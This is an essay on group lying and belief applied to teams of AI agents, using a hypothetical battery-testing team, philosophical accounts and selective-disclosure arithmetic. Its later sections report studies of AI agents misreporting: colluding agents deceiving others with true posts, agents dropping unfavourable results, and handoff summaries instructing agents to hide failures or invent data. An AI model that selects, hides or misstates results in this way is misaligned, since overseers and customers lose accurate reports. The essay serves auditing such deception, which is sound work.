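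Suppose the battery company's freight agents stop sending the battery by air and its warranty agents set aside money for burn claims, while the company publicly states that the battery is safe. These actions are evidence against the company's sincerity, but they are not decisive, since a cautious company might take the same steps over a 2% risk. An assessor would need several actions that make little sense unless the company believed the battery was unsafe.

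Moen points out a further limit. Suppose all three members of a group believe p, but two vote against it to prevent a conclusion they dislike. The group then rejects something every member believes. From the outside it seems to be malfunctioning, and only the members' motives explain the vote. Behaviour should therefore be read together with the agents' separate answers.

### The organization's record

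Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, ties group belief to what operative members believe in their roles. Her main proposal is a test for honest statements by organizations that claim expertise. It has two parts:

- **Narrative coherence:** the statement must not conflict with the group's earlier statements, its knowledge, or the beliefs of the subgroups responsible for the matter, unless the group gives a coherent rationale.
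- **Narrative intention:** if the group deliberately formed a position on the matter, it must have done so in good faith and on the best available evidence.

Hormio's real-world example is the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 2019 its new administrator announced that climate change was not a top environmental crisis, although the agency's scientists had reported otherwise for years. He had the authority to speak for the agency, and no new evidence had made the threat look smaller. She concludes that the agency lied, whether or not the administrator believed what he said.

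The verdict is clearer in Hormio's invented case of a fossil fuel company. The company's scientists confirm climate science in an internal report. Its directors sincerely reject the report on ideological grounds, and the company then advertises that the science is poorly understood. Hormio holds that the directors are the operative members on how the company should respond, but the scientists are the operative members on whether the science is reliable, so the company believes what its scientists reported. She adds that the case would be different if the company accepted the science but argued that economic concerns made immediate action unnecessary. By that standard, the EPA case is harder than she allows, because ranking environmental crises is partly a policy judgment.

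Her division of authority is useful for teams of agents. In the original battery team, the testing agents are the operative members for the test results, so the spokesperson agent's confidence is weak evidence of what the team believed about those results.

An organization that says something false may be confused or mistaken rather than lying. To tell the difference, Hormio suggests looking at how far the statement departs from what the group knew and how often the group repeats it. A few false statements may be a mistake, she says, but a repeated false message is a lie. The repetition test works badly for AI because a spokesperson agent that relies on one faulty summary page can honestly give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers in a day. Repetition becomes informative again if the agent keeps giving that answer after a correction has reached it.

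### Why a stored document is not yet a belief

An organization does not believe everything in its evidence pool just because its agents can search it in seconds. Under all of these accounts, storing a document is not enough, and somebody has to believe it, accept it, rely on it as a reason or act on it. Suppose the pool contains an old report that the casing leaks and a newer one that it does not. If storage were enough, the company would believe both, even if no agent had opened either file.

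Hormio comes closest to counting files as knowledge. In her example, three members of a choir of 50 handle the bookings, and only they know the provisional dates of the autumn concerts. She holds that the choir knows the dates too, in what she calls the operating sense. Such knowledge may exist only in files that the responsible members can open, but it must still belong to the relevant roles and the appropriate lines of communication. Her fossil fuel case meets this condition because the scientists sent their report to the board.

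The original battery team recorded the charging temperature and the leaks in separate logs. It is reasonable to say the team knew each measurement, since a testing agent recorded it as part of its job. The claim that the team believed fast charging could cause a leak is much weaker, because no file said so and no agent had the task of comparing the logs. That claim would be stronger if the summary agent's instructions had included the comparison, or if the heat agent had sent it a message about the leaks.

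An unread file may still show what the organization should have known, and Schwengerer's argument implies that a company can deserve blame for missing such evidence. But establishing what an organization should have known is different from establishing what it believed when it issued the statement.

### Confidence short of belief

Yes-or-no judgments can also conceal how close a group was to believing something. Suppose each agent on the panel accepts a claim only if its confidence is above 95%. Agent A is 99% confident in the cell and 99% in the casing. Agent B is 99% confident in the cell and 90% in the casing, and agent C has the reverse confidence levels. The agents accept the same parts as before, but B now thinks the casing probably passes and doesn't accept it only because its confidence is below the threshold.

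One simple way to find the group's confidence is to average. The panel is then 96% confident in each part. If the two kinds of failure are independent, its confidence that the battery is safe is

0.96 × 0.96 ≈ 0.92,

which is below the threshold. It would rise above 95% only if more than three quarters of the batteries with a bad cell also had a bad casing. So the same votes are compatible with the group's believing that the battery is safe and with its not believing it.

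*Believing is said of groups in many ways* uses a similar calculation against the premise-based account. For each of three diseases, the members of a public health committee are on average 97% confident that smoking does not cause it. If the committee treats the risks as independent, its confidence that smoking causes none of the three is just over 91%. Votes on the premises discard the probabilities needed to calculate this. Averaging has its own faults. For instance, two risks can be independent according to every member's probabilities but not according to the average. But the objection does not depend on averaging, since any reasonable way of combining probabilities will produce similar cases.

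A company that is 92% confident its battery is safe and publishes "This battery is safe" presents as settled something it doubts, though it does not disbelieve the statement. Whether this is a lie depends on how strictly one reads the schema's second condition. An assessor should therefore ask agents for probabilities as well as verdicts, and ask about the whole battery as well as its parts.

### Collecting the evidence

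Each account directs an assessor to different evidence, and each kind of evidence can mislead.

| Account | What to collect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summative | Each agent's separate answer on whether the battery is safe | Agents that have seen one another's answers may copy them |
| Premise-based | The votes on each part, the voting rule and its version history | Someone may have changed the rule to get a result |
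| Joint acceptance | Messages or shared-memory entries in which agents accept a team position | The position may be a cover story, or the operator may have imposed it |
| Lackey's | The agents' answers and the reasons each relied on | The reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that moved it |
| Functional | Shipments, charging limits, warranty reserves and other actions | Caution can look like a belief that the battery is dangerous |
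| Hormio's test for honesty | Earlier statements, findings of the responsible agents, reasons for any change | The record may be incomplete or false |
| Fictionalist (Moen's) | Who set the questions and the rule, and what they wanted | Several people may have shared control |

Timing matters for all of them because the assessor wants to know what the team believed when it issued the statement. It is therefore best to question copies of the agents with their contexts restored to that moment. Even then, a question can create the belief it is meant to detect. An agent asked whether fast charging takes the battery above 50 °C may search the store, find the log and answer yes, even though it had never considered the matter before.

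Assessors can also test for belief by rerunning a group's deliberations. Lackey argues that a group does not believe something if its deliberations on the same evidence would easily have come out differently. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* replies that individuals also form different beliefs when they have to hurry. So a panel that changes its answer after a longer discussion may still have believed its first one. But if an assessor reruns the discussion 20 times under the same conditions and the panel calls the battery safe in 11 of them, the original verdict is weak evidence that the team believed anything.

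When the accounts disagree, the assessor can use more than one. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* argues for pluralism, the view that different senses of group belief serve different purposes. A fine puts pressure on a company's board through its shareholders, so it may be appropriate if most of the directors disbelieved the company's statement. An order to change internal rules is suitable when those rules produced the belief that the company publicly denied. For the battery panel, an accurate finding would be that two of the three agents thought the battery unsafe, but the company's voting rule produced the verdict "safe". Writing "the organization knew" would conceal the most important fact, that the verdict depended on the choice of rule.

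## Deciding whether sincere agents together told a lie

On Lackey's view, a company can delegate speaking but not believing, so it can say something it disbelieves without any member lying. For example, its press officer may believe what she says, while the directors, who disbelieve it, say nothing.

*On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself* (Hyska, 2023) describes such a case. At a press conference, someone asks a drug company's spokesperson whether its slow-release opioid is safe when the pill's coating is crushed. She has the authority to answer but no time to consult anyone, so she guesses what the company believes and says yes. Most of the board believe the opposite, because confidential tests showed that a damaged coating raises the risk of overdose and addiction.

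Nobody in the company has lied, but it is less clear whether the company has, because Lackey also requires that it intended to be deceptive. In *Would We Lie To You?*, Boyd worries that different combinations of members may be responsible for what a group says, believes and intends, which makes it hard to determine when the group is lying. In *Knowledge Lies and Group Lies*, the philosopher Julia Staffel treats group lies as a special kind of lie because they are not straightforwardly related to lies by the group's members. A member can also lie without the group lying, as when an employee with no authority to speak for a company lies to a customer.

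### Three versions of the battery team

Suppose the summary agent has read the full logs and concluded that fast charging can make the battery leak. It expects a warning to reduce sales, so it writes the same page as before. The spokesperson agent reads the page and gives the customer the same answer in good faith.

This version fits Lackey's argument. The spokesperson agent believes its answer, and every line on the summary page is true, so no agent has asserted anything it disbelieves. The summary agent is only one of five, but its job is to combine the results, so it is the natural operative member on the safety of the whole battery. Hormio allows a minority to settle what a group believes when members have unequal standing. In her example, the two founders of a five-piece band, who write all its songs, can say on the band's behalf which song is its best.

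However, the summary agent is sincere only in the narrow sense that its context supports each line it wrote. It knew the answer would be false and arranged for another agent to give it. Without that agent's knowledge and motive, the team would only have made a mistake. The case therefore shows that the speaker can be innocent when a team lies, but not that every member can be.

The original battery team is a harder test, because there the facts were scattered and no agent had put them together. On most accounts of group belief, the team did not disbelieve its answer. The premise-based account is a possible exception because, as Dunn states it, a group also believes whatever follows from its other beliefs. If the charging agent settles what the team believes about charging and the heat agent what it believes about leaks, the team believes that

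- fast charging warms the battery to 52 °C, and
- the battery can leak after several hours at 50 °C.

If we add the obvious premise that a battery that can leak at 50 °C is not safe for a night at 52 °C, the team disbelieves its own answer even though no agent does. This is the best argument that sincere agents can lie together, but it is weak. The premise-based rule makes most sense for groups that have considered the premises together, as the inspection panel did, and nobody asked the battery team to consider these two measurements. If every conclusion that follows from an organization's records counted as its belief, almost any large organization would disbelieve many of its own statements without knowing it. And even if the team did disbelieve its answer, nobody in it meant to deceive the customer.

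In the remaining version, the agents disagree and a rule picks the answer. On the panel of three inspection agents, two think the battery is unsafe, but voting on each part produces the verdict "safe". Hormio distinguishes between what a group decides and what it believes. A hiring committee, she writes, may have to choose a candidate under rules imposed from above without believing that this candidate is the best. Likewise, the panel may have produced the verdict "safe" without believing it. The false statement looks like an error if the company adopted the rule because it expected reliable verdicts, but if someone adopted it because it would outvote the doubters, that person used the panel to deceive.

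### Whether a group lie needs an intention to deceive

The schema's third condition is disputed even for individuals. Marsili discusses a robber, Pete, who knows that camera footage proves beyond doubt that he was there. Pete denies it anyway, but only because a local law will lower his bail if he does. He seems to be lying, although he doesn't hope to convince anyone.

Lackey answers that a liar must intend to be deceptive but need not intend to deceive. A speaker intends to be deceptive if they intend either to make someone believe the statement or to conceal information about whether it is true. She could say that Pete is concealing where he was. The philosopher Don Fallis objects that nobody can conceal information from people who already have it, and the police have the recording. Pete might irrationally intend to conceal it anyway, but Marsili points out that he would still be lying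 if he were rational and wanted only the lower bail.

Marsili gives a parallel case for a company. Volkswagen really did fit its cars with software that cheated emissions tests. In his invented sequel, everyone has seen proof that the board commissioned the software, but a legal loophole protects the directors as long as the company never admits this. Volkswagen therefore states that the board knew nothing. It only needs the statements on record and doesn't expect the public or the jury to believe them. Marsili concludes that a group can lie without intending to deceive, provided that it genuinely asserts something and does so insincerely.

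Staffel's other topic, knowledge lies, is also a problem for the condition. A knowledge liar wants to stop people from knowing something true, but not necessarily to make them believe something false. *Knowledge-lies re-examined* describes speakers who lie so obviously that listeners stop trusting any testimony on the subject. An operator could create the same distrust by having a dozen spokesperson agents give customers conflicting answers about the battery. Lackey's wider condition may cover this case, since the operator would be keeping information from customers.

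Lackey has her own reason for linking lying to deception. *Selfless assertions* (2018) discusses speakers who assert something they don't believe because they see that the evidence supports it. For example, a teacher may be unable to believe in evolution but teach it because she recognizes the strength of the science. She is not lying, and Lackey argues that only a definition tied to deception gives that result. Similarly, if every test supports the safety of a new battery, a company might announce that it is safe even though its directors distrust it.

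Dropping the condition creates a further problem when the speaker is a group. Pete knows that he is saying something false, and so does Volkswagen in Marsili's example. An individual who asserts what he disbelieves usually knows this, but a group may not. In Hyska's case, the drug company's board learns of the statement only afterwards. If assertion and disbelief were enough for a lie, the company would have lied because of a breakdown in communication.

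One possible fix is to require knowledge instead of the intention. Someone with authority over the matter must have known that the statement, or one like it, would go out and must have believed it was false. Marsili's Volkswagen and the battery team with the informed summary agent meet this requirement, but the drug company and the original battery team don't. The change doesn't resolve the teacher's case, so an assessor would still have to treat selfless assertions as an exception.

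Whichever condition an assessor uses, it is easier to infer in some settings than in others. Hormio observes that a company that buys advertising space and uses persuasive language to state something it disbelieves can hardly deny that it meant to deceive. An answer that a spokesperson agent improvises in a chat window does not support the same inference, because perhaps nobody planned it.

### Insincerity and group bullshit

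The schema also requires outright disbelief, which Marsili thinks is too strict. In an example loosely based on the run-up to the Iraq war, a government's security council considers it unlikely, but possible, that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. It hides the contrary evidence and publishes a memorandum stating that Iraq has them. The council never ruled the weapons out, so it didn't strictly disbelieve the memorandum, yet it seems to have lied.

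Marsili proposes that a group is insincere if it is more confident that its statement is false than that it is true. The security council meets this condition. The council would also count as insincere if a group only had to lack belief in what it asserts, but so would groups that have no view at all. Marsili adapts a partly invented example from Lackey. After the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, environmental groups criticize BP for spraying toxic dispersants, and BP's managers agree to reply that the dispersants are safe. They have no idea whether this is true and never try to find out. This is group bullshit, in which a group asserts something without caring whether it is true. Marsili's condition separates it from lying, since BP is no more confident that its statement is false than that it is true.

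A condition stated in terms of confidence needs a way to combine the confidence of different members. Marsili leaves this open and illustrates the difficulty with a group in which 30% think the statement certainly or probably true, 40% think it certainly or probably false, and 30% are simply uncertain. The inspection panel shows how much can depend on the numbers behind a vote. Suppose that each agent is 97% confident in any part it passes and 10% confident in any part it fails. The panel's average confidence is then the same for the cell and for the casing:

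(0.97 + 0.97 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.68.

If the two kinds of failure are independent, the panel's confidence in the whole battery is 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.46. Averaging the three agents' confidence in the whole battery gives about 0.38. Either way, the panel thinks its statement is more likely false than true, so the statement is insincere. But the cautious agents described earlier could cast the same votes, and their average confidence in the battery was 92%, so their statement would be sincere by Marsili's condition.

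Groups can also misrepresent what they intend. Marsili imagines a university faculty that wants money from a disgraced donor but is almost certain the donor will never offer any again. It promises students that it will never accept the donor's money, but decides to take any that is offered. The faculty believes that it will never accept the money, but it does not intend to keep its promise. A battery manufacturer would do the same if its spokesperson agent promised to replace every battery that leaked, when the manufacturer expected no leaks and had told its claims agents to refuse replacements.

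To cover both kinds of insincerity, Marsili defines it in terms of the mental state that a statement expresses. If Ψ is that state, such as a belief or an intention, and p is its content, the group is insincere when

it is closer to Ψ(not-p) than to Ψ(p).

For an ordinary factual claim, Ψ is belief, and this becomes the condition about confidence. For a pledge, Ψ can also be an intention, so the assessor has to compare what the organization promised with what it was set to do.

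Group bullshit may be a more common risk than lying for a team of agents, because no member has to know the truth. It does require indifference to the truth, which incomplete testing alone doesn't establish. In the original battery team, three agents measured the battery carefully and the spokesperson agent relied on their results. If the designer had instead instructed the spokesperson agent to reassure customers whatever the summary page contained, the team's answers would have been bullshit even when they were true, although each testing agent had done its best to be accurate.

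### Hyska's objection

Lackey wants a theory that stops groups from avoiding blame by manipulating the conditions for lying. Hyska argues that Lackey's theory still lets them do this. Suppose an executive deliberately kept the spokesperson away from the test results, and kept the board from hearing of her statement until later, so that nobody could say the company had intended to deceive.

Many philosophers hold that a group intends something only if its members intend it or have at least jointly committed themselves to it. By those standards, the company still didn't intend to deceive, because the board didn't know that the spokesperson would speak. It therefore didn't lie, and the executive's plan worked.

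Lackey could adopt a functional or interpretive account of group intention instead. On such accounts, a company intends to deceive if its parts together work as an intention would, or if attributing that intention to it helps explain and predict what it does, even when few members know about the statement. But Lackey holds that a group's state can differ from its members' states only where one person can authorize another to act for her. This is her reason for treating assertion and belief differently. Hyska argues that nobody can intend something on another person's behalf, so by Lackey's own principle a group's intentions cannot differ from its members' either. If Lackey keeps the principle, the scheming company does not count as having lied, but without it her different treatment of assertion and belief looks arbitrary.

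Hyska considers a weaker principle, on which only states that are entirely independent of the members require delegation. A functional intention would not require it, because it still depends on what the members are like. She replies that this would not explain why intention should be treated functionally and belief should not.

Marsili's definition avoids the problem by not requiring an intention, but it also counts the company as lying in the innocent version of the case. The knowledge requirement suggested above separates the two versions. The executive knew about the tests and expected someone to give a false reassurance, so the company lied if he had authority over the matter. If a junior employee had schemed in the same way, he would have deceived the public, but the company would not have lied. Another reply, which Schwengerer gives about Philip Morris, is to accept that the company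 did not lie and blame it for something else. Deliberately keeping a spokesperson ignorant is plainly wrong in itself.

Hyska also points out that a group may know its own beliefs poorly. A person can tell whether she believes that grass is green by considering whether it is green, but to tell what their group believes, members have to consider what the others believe. Every director of the drug company might have read the tests and assumed that the others hadn't. On Lackey's account, the company would then believe that the pill was unsafe when crushed, while also believing that it believed the opposite. This could easily happen to agents with separate contexts. If all three testing agents worked out the danger and each supposed that the others had cleared the battery, the team would disbelieve its own answer without any member knowing that it did.

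### Whether only individuals lie

A deflationist would say that there is no need to look for a group's belief and intention, because every group lie consists of what individuals did. Ludwig's account of spokespersons suggests this view. Lackey quotes him as saying that group action through a proxy "calls upon every member of the group to contribute".

In the version with the informed summary agent, a deflationist would say that one agent withheld a danger, another passed on a false reassurance in good faith, and the manufacturer had agreed to stand by its spokesperson's answers. That description seems to leave out nothing important, and the assessor can use it to find the agent or person whose conduct has to change.

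Lackey worries about how companies use such descriptions. When regulators caught Volkswagen cheating, it blamed "a couple of software engineers". But blaming the group can also protect guilty individuals. National Semiconductor, which failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department, accepted complete responsibility as a company and denied that any employee deserved blame. Companies can use either kind of description to evade responsibility, so an assessor has reason to give both. The facts about individual agents come first, because an assessor can establish what the summary agent knew without deciding which theory of groups is correct.

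### The verdicts

The judgments in the table treat the answer as the team's own statement and assume that the battery is unsafe. For the panel, they also assume that nobody chose the voting rule to mislead.

| Account | Summary agent knows | Facts are scattered | Rule settles a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple summative | Error by the team; the summary agent misled it | Error | Error: most agents disbelieve the statement, but none intends to deceive |
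| Premise-based | Lie, if the summary agent's intention counts as the team's | Error: at most a disbelief that nobody noticed | Error |
| Joint acceptance | Error, and a blameworthy one; the summary agent misled the team | Error | Error, if the agents accepted the result as the team's position |
| Lackey's | Lie, if the summary agent's belief and intention count as the team's | Error | Error, for lack of an intention to be deceptive |
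| Hormio's | Lie | Error or confusion | Possible lie, unless there was a good-faith reason for the rule |
| Marsili's | Lie, if the summary agent's confidence counts as the team's | Error, unless the team believes all that follows from its logs | Lie at 46% confidence; error at 92% |
| Deflationary (Ludwig's) | Deception by the summary agent; error by those who stand by the answer | Error | Error, if those responsible act on the statement themselves |

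In any version, an answer that would otherwise be an error is bullshit if those responsible for it did not care whether it was true. If the spokesperson agent had said only that the tests found no faults, an answer classed as a lie would instead be misleading, though it would still count as a lie on Lackey's broader definition of assertion.

On every account, if the summary agent knows the truth, someone in the team has deliberately deceived, whether or not the team has lied. If the facts are scattered, the team has not lied on any account that requires an intention to deceive. An assessor could conclude that it lied only by dropping that requirement and also crediting the team with every conclusion that follows from its logs. Any verdict on the panel is less secure, because it depends on how confident the agents were and why someone chose the rule.

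## Checking whether true reports were selected to mislead

A team of agents can mislead a customer with only true reports if the customer doesn't know the reports were selected. The philosopher Jennifer Saul points out in *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021) that statistics can mislead without being false. The summary agent that knew about the leaks misled the customer this way by writing a page of true statements that omitted the danger.

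### The arithmetic of a selected sample

Suppose the battery team runs ten independent tests. Each test finds no fault with probability 0.9 if the battery is safe and 0.5 if it is not. Five tests find no fault and five find faults. A customer initially thinks the battery is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The customer hears only about the five tests that found no fault and assumes they were the only tests.

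By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds that the battery is safe by a ratio for each result. A clean result multiplies them by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and a fault by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The odds and the corresponding probabilities are then:

- five clean results: 1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9 to 1, or about 95% for "safe";
- all ten results: 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.006 to 1, or about 0.6%.

The customer calculated correctly, and her only mistake was about how the five results had reached her. A different belief about that would have changed her answer.

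| What the customer believes about the five clean results | Probability that the battery is safe |
|---|---|
| The team ran five tests and reported them all | 95% |
| The team ran ten tests and would report five clean ones if it had at least five | 62% |
| The team kept testing until it had five clean results | 50% |
| The team ran ten tests and reported every clean one | 0.6% |

The figure is 62% because a safe battery almost always gives at least five clean results in ten tests, but an unsafe one also does so about 62% of the time. If the team can test for as long as it likes, every battery eventually produces five clean results, so the customer learns nothing from them. An assessor therefore can't judge a set of true results without knowing how many tests the team ran and what rule it used to choose which results to report.

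### Selective sharing in science

The tobacco industry used this kind of selection on a large scale. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes a pamphlet that an industry committee sent to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers in 1954. The pamphlet emphasized research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. The industry also funded its own studies and published only the favourable ones.

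Weatherall and colleagues built a simulation to test whether such tactics could work without any false data. In it, scientists compare a familiar treatment A, which succeeds half the time, with a new treatment B, which succeeds slightly more often. Those who favour B test it, share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers initially doubt B and learn from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who searches all the scientists' results and forwards only those that favour A.

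The propagandist always has material because small studies often point the wrong way. If B succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient studies will show it succeeding in fewer than half the patients. With 1,000 patients per study, fewer than one in a thousand will. On average, a policy maker's confidence b in treatment B changes from one round to the next as

b(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × b(t),

where the scientists' factor Y_S is greater than 1 and the propagandist's factor Y_P is less than 1. If their product is below 1, the policy makers drift toward the false belief. In many of the simulations, the scientists reached the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite, although every result they had received was real.

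The propagandist did best when the treatments were hard to tell apart, the studies were small and each policy maker consulted few scientists. Adding scientists often made things worse if each policy maker still consulted the same number, because the propagandist then had more misleading results to forward. An operator could likewise make things worse by adding testing agents when the spokesperson agent still reads only one page.

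A propagandist that runs its own studies does best by making them as small as possible. With 1,000 trials of B, it could call each trial a study and publish only the failures, about 450 of them.

Selection can also distort beliefs when nobody intends it to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The policy makers still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked results at random, and never faster. A summary agent told to write a "balanced" page could have the same effect.

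The simulation shows that selective sharing can work, but it does not measure how much of the delay in tobacco regulation was due to it. Its simulated policy makers also do not account for the fact that the propagandist's results all point the same way. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real audiences might protect themselves by taking selection into account, but leave open how well this would work.

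### Deceiving AI agents with true posts

Language models can be the audience too. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested whether a group of colluding agents could make other agents believe a rumour by posting only true messages. They call a piece of evidence locally true if it is fully consistent with the real facts. A set of evidence E meets their condition for a "global lie" if

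P(H_f | E) > P(H_r | E),

where H_f is a fabricated explanation and H_r the real one. In other words, the evidence makes the false explanation seem more likely than the true one.

"Global lie" is a misleading name for this condition, which concerns only what the audience comes to believe. Nobody has to assert the false explanation, disbelieve it or intend to deceive, so even an unlucky random sample could meet the condition. Intention matters only in the definition of colluders. Explicit colluders set out to deceive, whereas implicit colluders believe the false conclusion and pass it on sincerely. In the battery team, the summary agent that knew the truth would be an explicit colluder, and the spokesperson agent that trusted its page would be an implicit one. It seems harsh to call the spokesperson agent a colluder, since it hadn't agreed to any deception and didn't know of one.

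For the experiment, Hu and colleagues adapted a collection of tweets about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. Tweets labelled as true or non-rumours served as the evidence, and false or unverified rumours served as the conclusions the colluders promoted. Analyst agents, in the role of neutral assistants, read the colluders' posts and drew their own conclusions.

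The analysts adopted the promoted conclusion in 74.4% of cases on average across eight proprietary models and 70.6% across six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for Claude 3 Haiku. The evidence is mixed for Hu and colleagues' conclusion that stronger reasoning makes models more vulnerable. Most of the open-weight reasoning models were deceived more often than comparable ordinary models, but the largest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models was the hardest of the three to deceive.

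Checking by other agents didn't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues tried a majority vote among analysts and an AI judge that could read both the analysts' reports and the original posts. They report in the abstract that these downstream judges accepted the promoted conclusion more than 60% of the time, but in the body of the paper they say only "substantially above 50%". The AI judge did somewhat better than the vote. On the Charlie Hebdo event, a team of colluding agents that divided the work succeeded in 77.0% of cases, compared with 26.8% for a single agent.

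These rates don't measure the effect of selection alone. The main results include no analysts who read an unselected sample, so some analysts might have believed the rumours anyway. The colluders also reworded the evidence, and one of them was responsible for checking that it stayed true. Some of the promoted rumours were unverified rather than false, so believing them was not always an error. The experiment used text in a simulated social network, and all 14 models are now old. It still shows that an audience of AI agents offers little protection by itself, even when some members are assigned to check the others.

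### When silence gives bad news away

Economists have a more hopeful result about selection. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains that a seller may have to reveal private information if customers can verify it and disclosure costs little.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5. The seller can reveal the number or stay silent, but can't lie about it. If every seller stayed silent, customers would assume the average, 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would gain by revealing their number. Customers would then expect silent sellers to average 2, so those with a 3 would reveal theirs. The average would fall to 1.5, and those with a 2 would do the same. Only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to reveal their number, so a wary customer would assume that a silent seller has a 1.

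Jin and colleagues had people play this game in a laboratory. Senders nearly always revealed the highest numbers but often withheld intermediate ones. Receivers were too trusting and guessed that the hidden numbers were higher than they were, so senders gained by withholding them. Receivers made fewer mistakes after immediate, repeated feedback on their own guesses, but improved much more slowly when the feedback was delayed or covered only the group as a whole. A spokesperson agent that starts each conversation with a fresh context can't learn this way unless someone records its past mistakes for it.

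Wariness doesn't help much if the audience can't tell whether the silent party has anything to report. Grubb (2011), in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence*, shows that a sender can then partly hide bad news by passing for someone with nothing to report. Some senders also conceal good news so that their later silences look less suspicious. Sellers can also avoid collecting data that customers might ask for. Silence doesn't always mean bad news, however. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which the highest-rated restaurants didn't display their hygiene ratings, while those rated somewhat lower displayed theirs to stand out from worse ones.

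The battery customer's main obstacle is that she doesn't know how many tests the team ran. If she knew the team ran ten and reported every clean one, she could infer the five faults from the five missing results. Agents inside the team can notice gaps more easily. The designer could give the summary agent a list of all the tests the team ordered and tell it to ask about any without a result. This would help even if the testing agents preferred to report good news.

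### Selection by AI agents at work

Some evidence suggests that agents select results in ordinary work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff compare versions of a product. Staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agents recommended removing readings from unfavourable days. Some staff had directly asked for a justification for removing a particular date, so staff were selecting results too.

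Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write papers about it. Each system uses a scoring function to choose which experiment goes into the paper. This function should not use results on the test set, the data reserved for a final check. Luo and colleagues gave each function five experiments, then reversed their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. Both systems favoured experiments with high test scores even when the other scores were weak. Selecting experiments this way can inflate the published results without any intent to mislead.

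Agents sometimes know that they are reporting selectively. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites the InnovationEval case study, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that handoff summaries, which an agent writes so that it can continue a long task with a shorter context, sometimes contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. Reviewers flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, all from training runs.

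In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by contrast, agents started with more marketable claims and then dropped them in favour of negative results. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the coordinating agent caught every case because it had instructions to double-check their work. The evidence comes from only two research projects, but it suggests that a team can correct its members' reports if one agent has the job of checking them.

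### A procedure for the assessor

An assessor who reads only true reports has no false sentence to start from. The work has to begin with everything the team could have reported:

1. List the evidence pool as it stood when the statement went out. Include failed, repeated and abandoned tests, and compare the result files with task lists and computing bills, which may reveal tests that left no report.
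2. Trace each published result to the test that produced it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined numbers in papers by AI agents and found that about four in five unsupported ones did appear in the agents' files, but belonged to another experiment, measure or run. A search for the number alone would have accepted 87 to 95% of these.
3. Find what dropped out, and which agent last had it. Not every missing fact has a selector, since agents also simply fail to share what they find, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) records in 300 transcripts.
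4. Recompute the conclusion from the whole pool. A large change, like the fall from 95% to 0.6%, shows that the omission mattered. It doesn't show that anyone intended it.
5. Identify the selection rule, who set it and when. The assessor can rerun the summary agent on copies of the logs in which clean and faulty results have changed places. If it drops whichever results are bad, their content is driving the selection.
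6. Ask whether the audience knew the rule and the number of tests. If it knew both, it could have corrected for the selection.

Steps 1 and 5 require access to the logs. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor look for flaws of this kind in research by AI systems. The auditor classified 51% of the cases correctly when it read only the final papers and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

A result that the assessor can't trace may still be true. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that was right for 92% of the numbers it certified, but human readers could trace most of the numbers it had failed to certify. So an untraced result needs a closer look before the assessor concludes that it is deceptive.

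In the original battery case, step 3 reveals that the heat agent left the leaks out of its report and the spokesperson agent left the 45 °C limit out of its answer. Step 4 reverses the answer. The assessor then has to find out who set the limit and what they knew at the time.

### When selection is a fair summary

Every summary omits something, so selection can't be wrong in itself. As *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* points out, even people who say only true things tend to choose the ones that make them look good. The grading rubric in *Confidently Deceptive* accepts answers that are brief, omit irrelevant details, protect private information or openly refuse to disclose something. It counts withholding as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression.

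A practical test is whether someone who had seen the whole pool would give roughly the same answer to the audience's question. A page that reports "five clean tests and five faults" but leaves out the temperatures passes if the customer wants to know whether the battery is safe, but fails if she wants to know how hot it can safely get. Selection can even help the audience. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) shows that firms and their customers can both benefit when firms choose what to disclose based on what they have learned about the customers' preferences.

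A summary that fails this test can still be fair if it states its selection rule clearly enough for readers to correct for it. "We publish only clean results" isn't enough, because readers also need the number of tests. Leaving out a test because its thermometer broke is reasonable if the team also leaves out clean results for that reason. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists many choices that researchers can use to select results, such as the model, the number of runs and the rule for excluding outliers. Fixing these choices in advance prevents anyone from adjusting them to the results, but the choices can still be biased. For example, someone who expects faults above 45 °C can write a task sheet that limits tests to 45 °C before the first one is run.

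### Whether misleading is less wrong than lying

In *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), Saul argues that misleading someone is no better than lying to them if everything else is equal. Many people think misleading is less bad, and an organization caught selecting its results will probably say so. Saul allows exceptions in certain very special contexts, and according to a review of her book in Times Higher Education, the witness box may be one. That makes sense because a lawyer's job there is to ask about what the witness left out.

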